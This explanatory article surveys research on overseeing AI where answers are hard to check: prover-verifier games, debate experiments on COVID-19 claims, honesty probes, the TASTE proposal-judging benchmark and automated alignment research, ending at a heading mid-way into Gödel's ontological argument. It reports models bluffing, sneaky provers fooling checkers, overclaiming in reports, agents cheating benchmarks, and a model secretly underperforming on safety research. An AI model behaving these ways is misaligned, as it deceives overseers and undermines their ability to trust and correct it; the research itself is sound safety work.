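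The debate-training paper's warning about value judgements also applies here, because a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive or flattering arguments when there is no objective answer. Bob's most effective honest criticism was to point out a skipped step, which the judge could then look for. In a dispute about values, the two sides may disagree even if neither has skipped a step.

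### Solutions a small model can check

An earlier method from OpenAI, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also trained the judge. It was meant to address a problem with rewarding a model only for correct answers. As the model got better at school maths, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

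The researchers therefore trained a large prover to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. In each round, they first trained the small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned a reward for convincing the small model, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions became training examples for the small model in the next round, which helped it learn to catch similar errors.

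Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool, even for new provers trained only to fool it. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, people could judge these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and far more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

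A model rewarded only for correctness still solved more problems than one also trained for legibility. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They suggest a model could avoid it by solving the problem in its own way and then writing a separate explanation for the checker.

The relative sizes of the two models also mattered. The method worked when the judge had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When both models were the same size, the judge stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict the judge's mistakes.

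The method needs known correct answers, both to reward the sneaky role and to teach the small model when it was fooled, so developers can't apply it to contested claims.

### Does honesty carry over to questions nobody can check?

Developers may still be able to train honesty on checkable questions and hope that it carries over to questions that can't be checked. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* suggested that researchers could start testing whether it does with existing models. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* applies the idea to safety research, proposing to train models to seek the truth on easier tasks first. The first problem it raises is that the models might not do the same on harder tasks.

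The hope is reasonable because reporting what it believes is a simple policy that would serve a model well across many checkable tasks. Giving whatever answer the checker will accept is another such policy. The two policies produce the same answers wherever the checker is right, so rewards on those questions can't favour one over the other. But they produce different answers on the questions where people most need honesty.

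Some evidence suggests that the right answer can still be recovered from inside a model that has learned to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier, known as a probe, to a small model's internal activity, then trained the model on logic puzzles until it bluffed. The probe could still detect the right answer after the model had stopped giving it. But they had puzzles with known answers, which let them fit the probe and confirm that it worked.

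Another approach is to reward honesty separately from the task. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a model does its task and then writes a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the culprit can report itself, collect the reward and keep what it gained from misbehaving. They argue that models are less likely to hack this reward than the one for the task. A judge still has to check whether the confession is accurate, which is easier when the model has deleted a test than when it has slanted an argument.

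Greater ability also doesn't guarantee honesty. *K-Bench* (2026) had models carry out real requests from scientists and recorded how often their reports overclaimed. The rate ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, and two models with almost the same overall score overclaimed in 9.7% and 32.6%. *K-Bench* concludes that developers can train for honesty, although its data can't show which training choices made the difference.

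Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested the hope more directly in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* (February 2026). Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without labelled answers. One method looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that takes opposite values for a claim and its denial, just as one is true and the other false. The researchers compared such methods with probes trained on easy labelled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then applied to harder ones.

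The first difficulty listed in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) is that another feature may stand out more than truth. Like truth, "a liberal would agree with this" can give opposite verdicts on a claim and its denial. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency requirement of one leading method. In the 2026 paper's tests, some maths problems came with a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by over ten percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy.

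Real data may also be lopsided. Someone looking for rare sabotage by an AI system will have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. The researchers tested this with sequences of computer commands, nearly all of them safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. No unsupervised method exceeded 75%. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model. The 87% result is perhaps the best evidence here that truthfulness can carry over from an easy task to a very different one.

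The remaining difficulty concerns contested claims. Some questions have no answer that the model could know, and a good method should be unsure about them. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as typically liberal or conservative statements about what ought to be done. The methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the maths. One method classified every liberal answer as correct, so a person who consulted it about a political dispute would have received a confident verdict that reflected one side's views.

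Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled questions to an unsupervised method, sometimes helped, but never reliably. The researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, so better methods may exist. They could see the failures only because they had built datasets with known labels. If a company used such a method to find AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it would have no labels to compare the results with, and might not learn that the method had failed until after serious harm.

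## Disputed facts before human judges: debates about COVID-19

Some claims divide the public even though the evidence largely settles them. Large trials showed in 2020 that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, doesn't help people hospitalized with COVID-19, but some people still believe it does. Because claims like this have known answers, researchers can use them to study what happens when a judge starts with a strong opinion, as people often do on contested subjects.

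In 2025 researchers had people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sometimes two copies of the model debated a claim, and sometimes a single copy argued for one side.

### Choosing judges with opposite views

People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), an ideal debate judge would have neutral prior beliefs and would not know which side the untrusted model favours. The COVID-19 researchers instead looked for judges who were not neutral.

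They surveyed 650 people in the United States about where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. They classed people as sceptical if they thought the virus was man-made and vaccines and masks were ineffective. After leaving out people whose answers were unclear or inconsistent, they chose 34 sceptical judges and 34 with mainstream views.

Each claim had a true-or-false label based on scientific evidence that the judges didn't see. The researchers wanted claims that a non-expert could either believe or disbelieve, that contained checkable facts, and that touched on people's existing beliefs. They left out vague claims and outdated facts. One claim was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as people who feel ill. Another was that hydroxychloroquine is consistently effective for hospital patients. GPT-4o matched the claims to each judge's survey answers,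 so judges saw claims on subjects they had already given opinions about.

Each judge first gave a verdict on a claim and a confidence level from 0 to 100. In consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o then argued that the claim was true or false, as the researchers had assigned, and the judge replied in writing after each of three rounds. In debate, two copies argued opposite sides. The models could cite web pages, with reliable sources for the true side and misinformation for the false side. The judge then gave a new verdict and confidence level.

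### One adviser or two

After a debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than after consultancy. The gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptical judges.

Mainstream judges had broadly accurate views of the pandemic, but when a single consultant argued against those views, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing.

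The judges' confidence showed a similar pattern. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Someone who is 90% confident and wrong scores 0.81 on that question, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which judges talked to one adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, a worse score than they would have got by saying 50% every time.

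All the judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised as a group, which may account for some of the 10 points between the two methods. The improvement in the Brier score is more convincing because it compares the same judges before and after each debate.

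It is also unclear whether debate really helped mainstream judges more than sceptical ones. The difference had a p-value of 0.13, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time even if debate helped both groups equally.

In their 2026 study of little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues avoided the selection problem by having each person judge only one debate. People who started out less confident gained more from the debate, so debates may help less on subjects like vaccines, where many people are very sure of their views. To test whether a correction spreads to related beliefs, the researchers had some people read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answer a question about another. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but a change of that size could easily be chance. Someone who learns from a debate that hydroxychloroquine doesn't work may still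 doubt vaccines as much as before.

The COVID-19 study also included claims about climate change, which only models judged in the first version. The updated version reports that people did better with debate than with consultancy on both topics, by 4 to 10 points. The COVID-19 gain was about 10 points, so the climate gain was presumably smaller.

### Scientific consensus as the answer key

The experiment counts a judge as accurate when the verdict matches the label, and the labels follow the scientific consensus. It therefore measures whether debate moves people towards that consensus. For hydroxychloroquine, this is as good as measuring whether debate moves them towards the truth, but the consensus can be wrong on other claims.

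One claim, labeled true in the answer key, was that the majority of coronaviruses have a winter seasonality. In a published debate before a model judge, one side pointed out that the common human coronaviruses peak in winter. The other replied that the family also includes many animal viruses, which often spread in any season. The judge ruled the claim false, which counted as an error. But the claim doesn't specify which coronaviruses it covers, so the judge's reading is at least defensible.

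The consensus can also be wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later changed its position. One claim labelled true in the experiment is that talking produces droplets small enough to stay in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. If researchers had run a similar experiment in spring 2020 with official statements as the answer key, they might have marked a judge wrong for concluding that the virus spreads through the air.

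This limits what we can learn from the result about more capable AI systems. People will most need help when a system has found something that experts don't yet believe. In the experiment, the side arguing for the truth had plenty of good sources, while the researchers often had to search unreliable websites for material supporting the other side. A model defending a true but unpopular conclusion would have most of the respectable sources against it. Debate might still help in that case, but an experiment with consensus labels can't test whether it would.

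### Disputed by people or left open by the evidence

The public is divided about whether COVID-19 vaccines work and about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Trials and later records give a clear answer on vaccines, and people disagree mainly because they haven't seen this evidence or don't trust those who report it. But scientists and intelligence agencies who have studied the available evidence on the laboratory question still disagree.

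A debate about a disputed fact can succeed by getting the judge to look at the evidence, but even a perfect debate about an open question should leave the judge uncertain. A protocol that requires an answer of "true" or "false" then makes the judge guess, and nobody could score that guess. So the success of debate on disputed facts is not evidence that it works on open questions, even if both look like controversies from outside.

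A weak judge may not be able to tell whether a question is settled or open. Another published debate concerned the false claim that blood pressure drugs make COVID-19 more severe. The honest debater cited data from over 12,000 patients that showed no increased risk. The other debater theorized that the drugs might increase the number of receptors the virus uses to enter cells. When the judge asked for data showing harm, that debater had no direct evidence and said the matter needed "further investigation". The judge reached the right verdict, but a debater who is losing on the evidence has a good reason to present a settled question as open, and a more skilful debater might convince the judge.

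A judge can also make the opposite mistake. After learning that the experts were right about vaccines, a judge may expect an equally clear answer about whether the virus came from a laboratory, and accept whichever side sounds more like an expert.

### Models that play sceptics

The researchers then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. They gave it the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each person in the human study and told it to judge as that person. These simulated judges were right 77.3% of the time after a debate, and 78.5% when the debaters had also read the judge's description. Without a description, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges. The researchers suggest that models with human-like personas could help supervise frontier AI.

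However, the imitation judges did not match the people they were playing very well. After a debate, they agreed with those people on 66% of claims, while GPT-4o without a description agreed with the same people on 68%. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 61% of claims, so the imitation judges shared few of the people's particular mistakes. We therefore can't infer from their scores how real sceptics would respond to a debate, and it isn't clear why the descriptions improved accuracy.

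The improvement may not generalize either, since debate didn't help the model that Carro and colleagues told to hold a false view. That view was about the subject of the debate, whereas the COVID-19 descriptions mixed demographic details with beliefs that were often only loosely related to the claim.

### How presentation moves a verdict

In the COVID-19 debates, the models mostly used evidence that contradicted the other side and seldom appealed to emotion. A model trained to win might learn other methods of persuasion. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

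The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. One debater correctly accuses his mother, who had locked him in at home to stop him playing, and the other argues that he staged it himself. The judges hadn't read the stories and knew only what the debaters told them. Both debaters had the same facts and were not allowed to invent any.

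For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a trick. In some of these, the side accusing the real culprit used the trick, and in others the side accusing an innocent person did, so a trick could make judges more or less accurate. They planned for 400 participants, with five judging each altered debate and 20 judging each ordinary one. They excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369.

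| Bias | What one debater did | Shift towards that side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Changed where earlier information appeared, so that it framed the argument | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language that added nothing | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Overlooked fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
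| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

With all the tricks combined, the debater who spoke first won about 67% of the time when using a trick and 50% when the opponent used one. Half of this gap, about 8.5 points, is roughly what a trick gains for either side compared with an ordinary debate. The combined effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But the confidence interval for each individual trick includes zero, so the study can't establish that any particular trick works, or that one works better than another.

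Several features of the design may have made the tricks look more powerful than they would be in a real debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the trick and moved none away from it. When they added a trick to one side's speeches, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a false choice or translate the jargon. Exposing such things is supposed to be the main advantage of debate. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, which a judge might have been right to consider.

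These tricks were fairly crude, though, and not adapted to the individual judge. The models used them because the researchers told them to, so the study can't show whether models would learn them in training. But critics in the debate-training experiment on maths did win by writing more, until the researchers penalised length.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that had used a trick, and 11% identified the kind of trick. Those who identified the side ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. The difference therefore may not mean that warning people about tricks protects them.

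The judges also identified the culprit only about half the time. They were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute the difference to speaking order. However, each story kept the same order in all of its debates, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier.

Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, as some researchers have proposed for courts. This seems worth testing, although a checklist can't help much if the stories differ in how much physical evidence they offer.

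Juries are another possible protection, but copies of one model may make a poor jury. Carro and colleagues found that in such panels, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models.

### Questions with no right answer

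Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates on questions that, unlike those about detective stories or vaccine claims, have no answer researchers can look up. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also disputes such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer. They treated each model's stable answer as its belief, though they acknowledge that this is a weak test.

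The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each debater argued both sides of every question. The researchers could not measure the judge's accuracy, because neither they nor the models had correct answers to compare its verdicts with. They could only count how often each debater won.

All four models won more often when they argued for positions they already held. The researchers see this as support for the idea behind debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A simpler explanation is that the debaters and the judge may already have shared many opinions, because language models learn from similar data. A debater arguing for its own view would then often be arguing for the judge's view too, and would win more often even if its arguments were no better.

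Two other results fit this explanation. When a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though those arguments won fewer debates. Haiku's verdicts also depended surprisingly little on who was arguing. It judged each question 24 times, with different pairs of debaters and with the sides swapped, and on average chose the same answer in 84.5% of those judgements.

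The debaters also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without the description. If developers used verdicts like these as rewards, they might mostly teach the debaters to repeat the judge's opinions, and they would have no answer key to check for this.

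## Judging AI safety research proposals

When AI safety researchers decide what to work on, they have no checkable proof that a proposal is good, and it may take years to find out whether the work was worth doing. AI companies plan to hand much of this research to AI systems, so people need to know how well those systems can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher had preferred, using 92 pairs. One proposal in the collection was about systems that monitor AI agents for bad behaviour. Developers usually test such a system by giving an attacking model a description of how it works. But a model running inside the system would also have access to other information, such as how long replies take, and the proposal was to measure whether this helps it attack. An experiment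 could answer that question, but a judge first has to decide whether the answer would be worth months of somebody's time.

### Scoring, discussing and rescoring

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme and work out what questions might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, and the model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged these new proposals.

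Four researchers worked on each question, at first alone. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs before scoring the proposals again. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

To find out how reliable these scores were, Baig and colleagues counted how often the two people in the other pair shared each researcher's preferences. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

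| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, one expert's preference barely predicted another's. The discussions didn't improve agreement overall, perhaps because two people who discuss a proposal can move closer to each other without moving closer to the other pair. Agreement was clearly above chance only among researchers who were still strongly confident afterwards, so Baig and colleagues kept only those judgements. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons and could easily be off by ten points.

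The recordings of the discussions help explain why experts disagreed so much. In about a third of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both people found the text confusing. A conversation can fix much of this. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An experiment might eventually show whose expectations were right, but it can't settle how much novelty should count.

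### What the pairs measure

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one confident researcher had scored both proposals, with scores at least two points apart. For proposals that answered different questions, this raised agreement from 64% to 79%. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40. That left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Six of the ten researchers supplied all the labels, and one of the six supplied 38.

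The benchmark therefore measures whether a model agrees with a confident researcher about proposals that the researcher considered far apart in quality. A funder who can afford one project will often have to choose between two good proposals, and TASTE contains few such choices. Baig and colleagues had little alternative to leaving most of them out, since a label that other experts disagree with is a poor basis for marking a model wrong. But we can't infer from a model's score on the clear cases how it would do on the contested ones.

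They estimated that people would score 77%. Often nobody in the other pair had judged both proposals, so they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of that pair and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

### How much 60% means

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by luck, is

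√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, a 95% interval of about two standard errors either way. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time. But the researchers tested 19 models, and if 19 people flipped coins, the best of them would do that well about half the time. The score by itself is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 shares the researchers' judgement at all. Luck is less likely because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning helped by the same amount in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. But many pairs share a proposal, so they carry less information than 92 independent pairs would.

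The 17-point gap between the model and people is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about two and a half standard errors. The estimate for people uses 85 pairs, excluding seven ties, and its interval runs from about 68% to 86%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, though, because the people had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models answered alone. Before the discussions, even strongly confident researchers whose scores were at least two points apart agreed with the other pair only 59% of the time on proposals for different questions. When a reader raised this, one of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

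Some of Fable 5's mistakes also came from judging how well a proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues had asked the researchers to judge each idea on its merits instead. The models had the same instruction but often didn't follow it. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs right when the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four right out of the 18 where both answered the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

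None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A model that reliably scored below chance would be a useful judge, because we could reverse its answers. But the lowest score was about 41%, and flipping a coin would give a score of 41% or less on this test about 6% of the time, so the lowest of 19 scores could easily be that low by luck.

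### Experts as the answer key

TASTE marks a model wrong for disagreeing with experts, whether its judgement is worse than theirs or better. This matters little while models are clearly weaker judges than people. Baig and colleagues point out that a model that predicted expert judgements well could stand in for the experts' feedback and speed up research. However, a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for recognising their mistakes, just as a judge in the COVID-19 debates would have lost marks for being right before the official consensus changed.

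We could instead carry out all 50 proposals and see which succeed, but that would take more than 33 person-years, since the fellowship they were written for gives each project two people for four months. Even then, we would learn which experiments gave clear results, but perhaps not which results would make a much more capable system safer.

Other benchmarks use standards that are easier to apply. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had models write proposals based on the research literature up to 2025, then measured how closely these matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers. This standard doesn't depend on a few people's opinions, but it rewards predicting what a field will do, even when the field follows a fashion that turns out to be a waste of time.

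*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead scored models by their results. Each of eight tasks had a fixed research problem, and the model designed a series of experiments that another AI agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each task with 2.3 times less computing, by the central estimate. The uncertainty is large, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end favours the model. So models may already be better than experts at designing experiments for a given problem. *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose the problem, because it can only score a model after someone has chosen one.

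### When the result can be measured

The same month as TASTE, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported much better results for automated researchers on a different kind of task. They picked ten known faults in language models that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score, then repeated the process for up to two days.

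The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60% to 70% would get 0.25. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is low if any of them is low, so an agent couldn't get a good score by raising one benchmark and neglecting the rest. With two benchmarks, for example, shares of 0.64 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.08.

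The agents never saw the test questions, and one other benchmark for each fault was completely hidden from them. Their top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers who had each published on one of the faults spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of runs ended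 with similar scores.

Claude Opus 4.8, which powered these agents, did no better than chance on TASTE. With a measure to work towards, it didn't need to recognise a good idea in advance, because trying a bad one took only half an hour. Its supervisors didn't need to either, because they could look at the score on the hidden benchmark even if they didn't understand why a method worked.

People still had to decide what to measure, and their measures missed some problems. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so it could miss a drop of up to 11 or 13 points. All ten reported methods made instruction-following worse, half of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

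Some agents also cheated, most often by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. None of the 39 became the reported method for a fault, although a more determined cheat might be harder to catch.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. So a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, at least for faults that an audit can detect.

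### A wrong assessment without sabotage

Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because of an argument another group of researchers published in May 2026. That group focused on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and especially on those where human judgement is systematically wrong. They argued that automated safety research depends on such tasks and could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to mislead anyone.

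In one proposed plan, each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. The aim is to estimate the probability that the new system is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately made deceptive, and readings of a model's internal activity. Judging how much this evidence reveals about the new system is a fuzzy task.

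AI agents trained on flawed human judgements will learn some of the flaws. The group gave several reasons to expect the resulting errors to be harder to find than those in human research. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model taking it that it is being tested. And agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

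Even if each study is sound, people may combine them wrongly. Suppose we initially think a system is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. Each study would always clear an honest system and has a 50% chance of catching a schemer. If the studies are independent, a schemer gets past all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and we can be 99.9% sure that the system is honest.

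Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and none of them can catch a schemer. The chance that a schemer gets past all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

The probability that the system is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, instead of 0.1%. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Agents that are copies of one model are likely to share assumptions like this, and their human reviewers may share them too. The problem is the same as with proof checkers that share a bug, except that here people may not know what the studies have in common.

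Judging proposals would be even harder if a model deliberately did poor work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

Human scientists also often share mistakes, and they usually recover from them. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887, and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905, led them to give it up. Physicists could be wrong for decades without causing serious harm, but the group worries that people may deploy a dangerous AI system before research exposes the mistake in its safety assessment.

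The argument shows how an assessment could go wrong but gives no estimate of how often this would happen. The claim that AI errors are harder to find than human ones is based mostly on reasoning, since nobody has compared the two across a large body of safety research. The point about shared assumptions is stronger because it requires only that people overestimate how independent their evidence is.

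The group saw two ways forward, both unfinished. Developers could train agents on checkable tasks and hope that good judgement carries over, though so far honesty has not carried over reliably. Or they could use debate or a similar method to break a safety assessment into smaller questions. Some of those questions would still be fuzzy, and existing methods can't combine answers well when their errors are correlated. For example, prover-estimator debate can make an argument more stable by adding evidence, but only if the evidence is independent.

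### Which research to hand over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided safety research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" research, progress means raising a score, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents. In normal science, experiments don't produce a single score, but researchers broadly agree on how to evaluate them. Conceptual research deals with questions that experiments can't settle directly, such as what a much more capable system might do if it had the chance. It is closer to philosophy, where experts often disagree even about what a good answer would look like.

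Carlsmith thought that conceptual research would be the hardest to automate safely, because people are worst at evaluating it. But he argued that automated experiments could help by improving methods such as debate, showing how models trained on checkable questions behave on other questions, and making it easier to tell from a model's internals whether it is reasoning honestly. People would then have better grounds for trusting a model's conceptual work, even where they couldn't check all of it.

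Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that only ease of verification matters. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports his view. It contains ideas that mathematicians still don't understand, but it was safe to leave to a model because the kernels could check it. But an experiment can be very hard to verify if it is meant to find out how a future system will behave.

Byrnes's test seems the better guide to what a developer can delegate today, but it doesn't refute Carlsmith's hope that conceptual work can be made easier to verify. Whether that works will also depend on fuzzy judgements. If a model turns out to be honest on every question that people can check, someone still has to decide what this implies about the questions they can't check.

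Even number-go-up research needs some of this judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls for many more benchmarks that AI agents can work on, partly to free people for research that agents can't do as easily. People would still decide which numbers are worth raising, and it is hard to measure whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. The proposal about monitoring systems involves both kinds of work. An agent could run the attacks, and a person could check the success rates by rerunning some of them. If the extra information did not help today's models, researchers would still have to judge whether it might help a more capable one.

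## Gödel's ontological argument: a valid proof from disputed premises

A research proposal is hard to judge partly because its author can't give a derivation showing that it is good. Kurt Gödel gave a derivation for the existence of God, and people still disagree about the conclusion even though computers have checked every step.

In the spring of 1970, Gödel asked Dana Scott, a fellow logician at Princeton, to keep some papers safe in case he fell ill or died. One was a brief sketch of the argument. Gödel had asked him to keep it confidential, but Scott soon presented a slightly altered version in a seminar, as Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recount in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. Word spread quickly, and Scott is still embarrassed about it.

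An ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists from definitions and general principles, without observing the world. Almost a thousand years ago, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that such a being must exist because existing would make it greater. Leibniz later objected that Anselm had only assumed that such a being is possible. Gödel set out to prove that possibility as well.

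### Five axioms about positive properties

Gödel's argument has one undefined term, "positive", which applies to properties. He explained that he meant it in a moral and aesthetic sense but never listed the positive properties. Scott's version has five axioms:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
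3. Being God-like is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

A God-like being is one that has every positive property. An essence of a thing is one of its properties that necessarily implies all the others. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. Logicians often explain necessity and possibility with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world and possible if it is true in at least one.

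The proof first shows that an impossible property can't be positive. If nothing could have a property, it implies every property, including its own negation, because there can be no counterexample. If the impossible property were positive, its negation would be positive too by axiom 2, which axiom 1 forbids. So every positive property is one that something could have. Being God-like is positive by axiom 3, so a God-like being exists in at least one possible world.

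Take any property of that being. If the property weren't positive, its negation would be, and the being would have to have both, which is impossible. So all of the being's properties are positive. By axiom 4 they are positive in every possible world, so any God-like being in any world must have them. Being God-like is therefore an essence of the being. By axiom 5 the being also has necessary existence, so there is a God-like being in every possible world, including ours.

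### What the computers found

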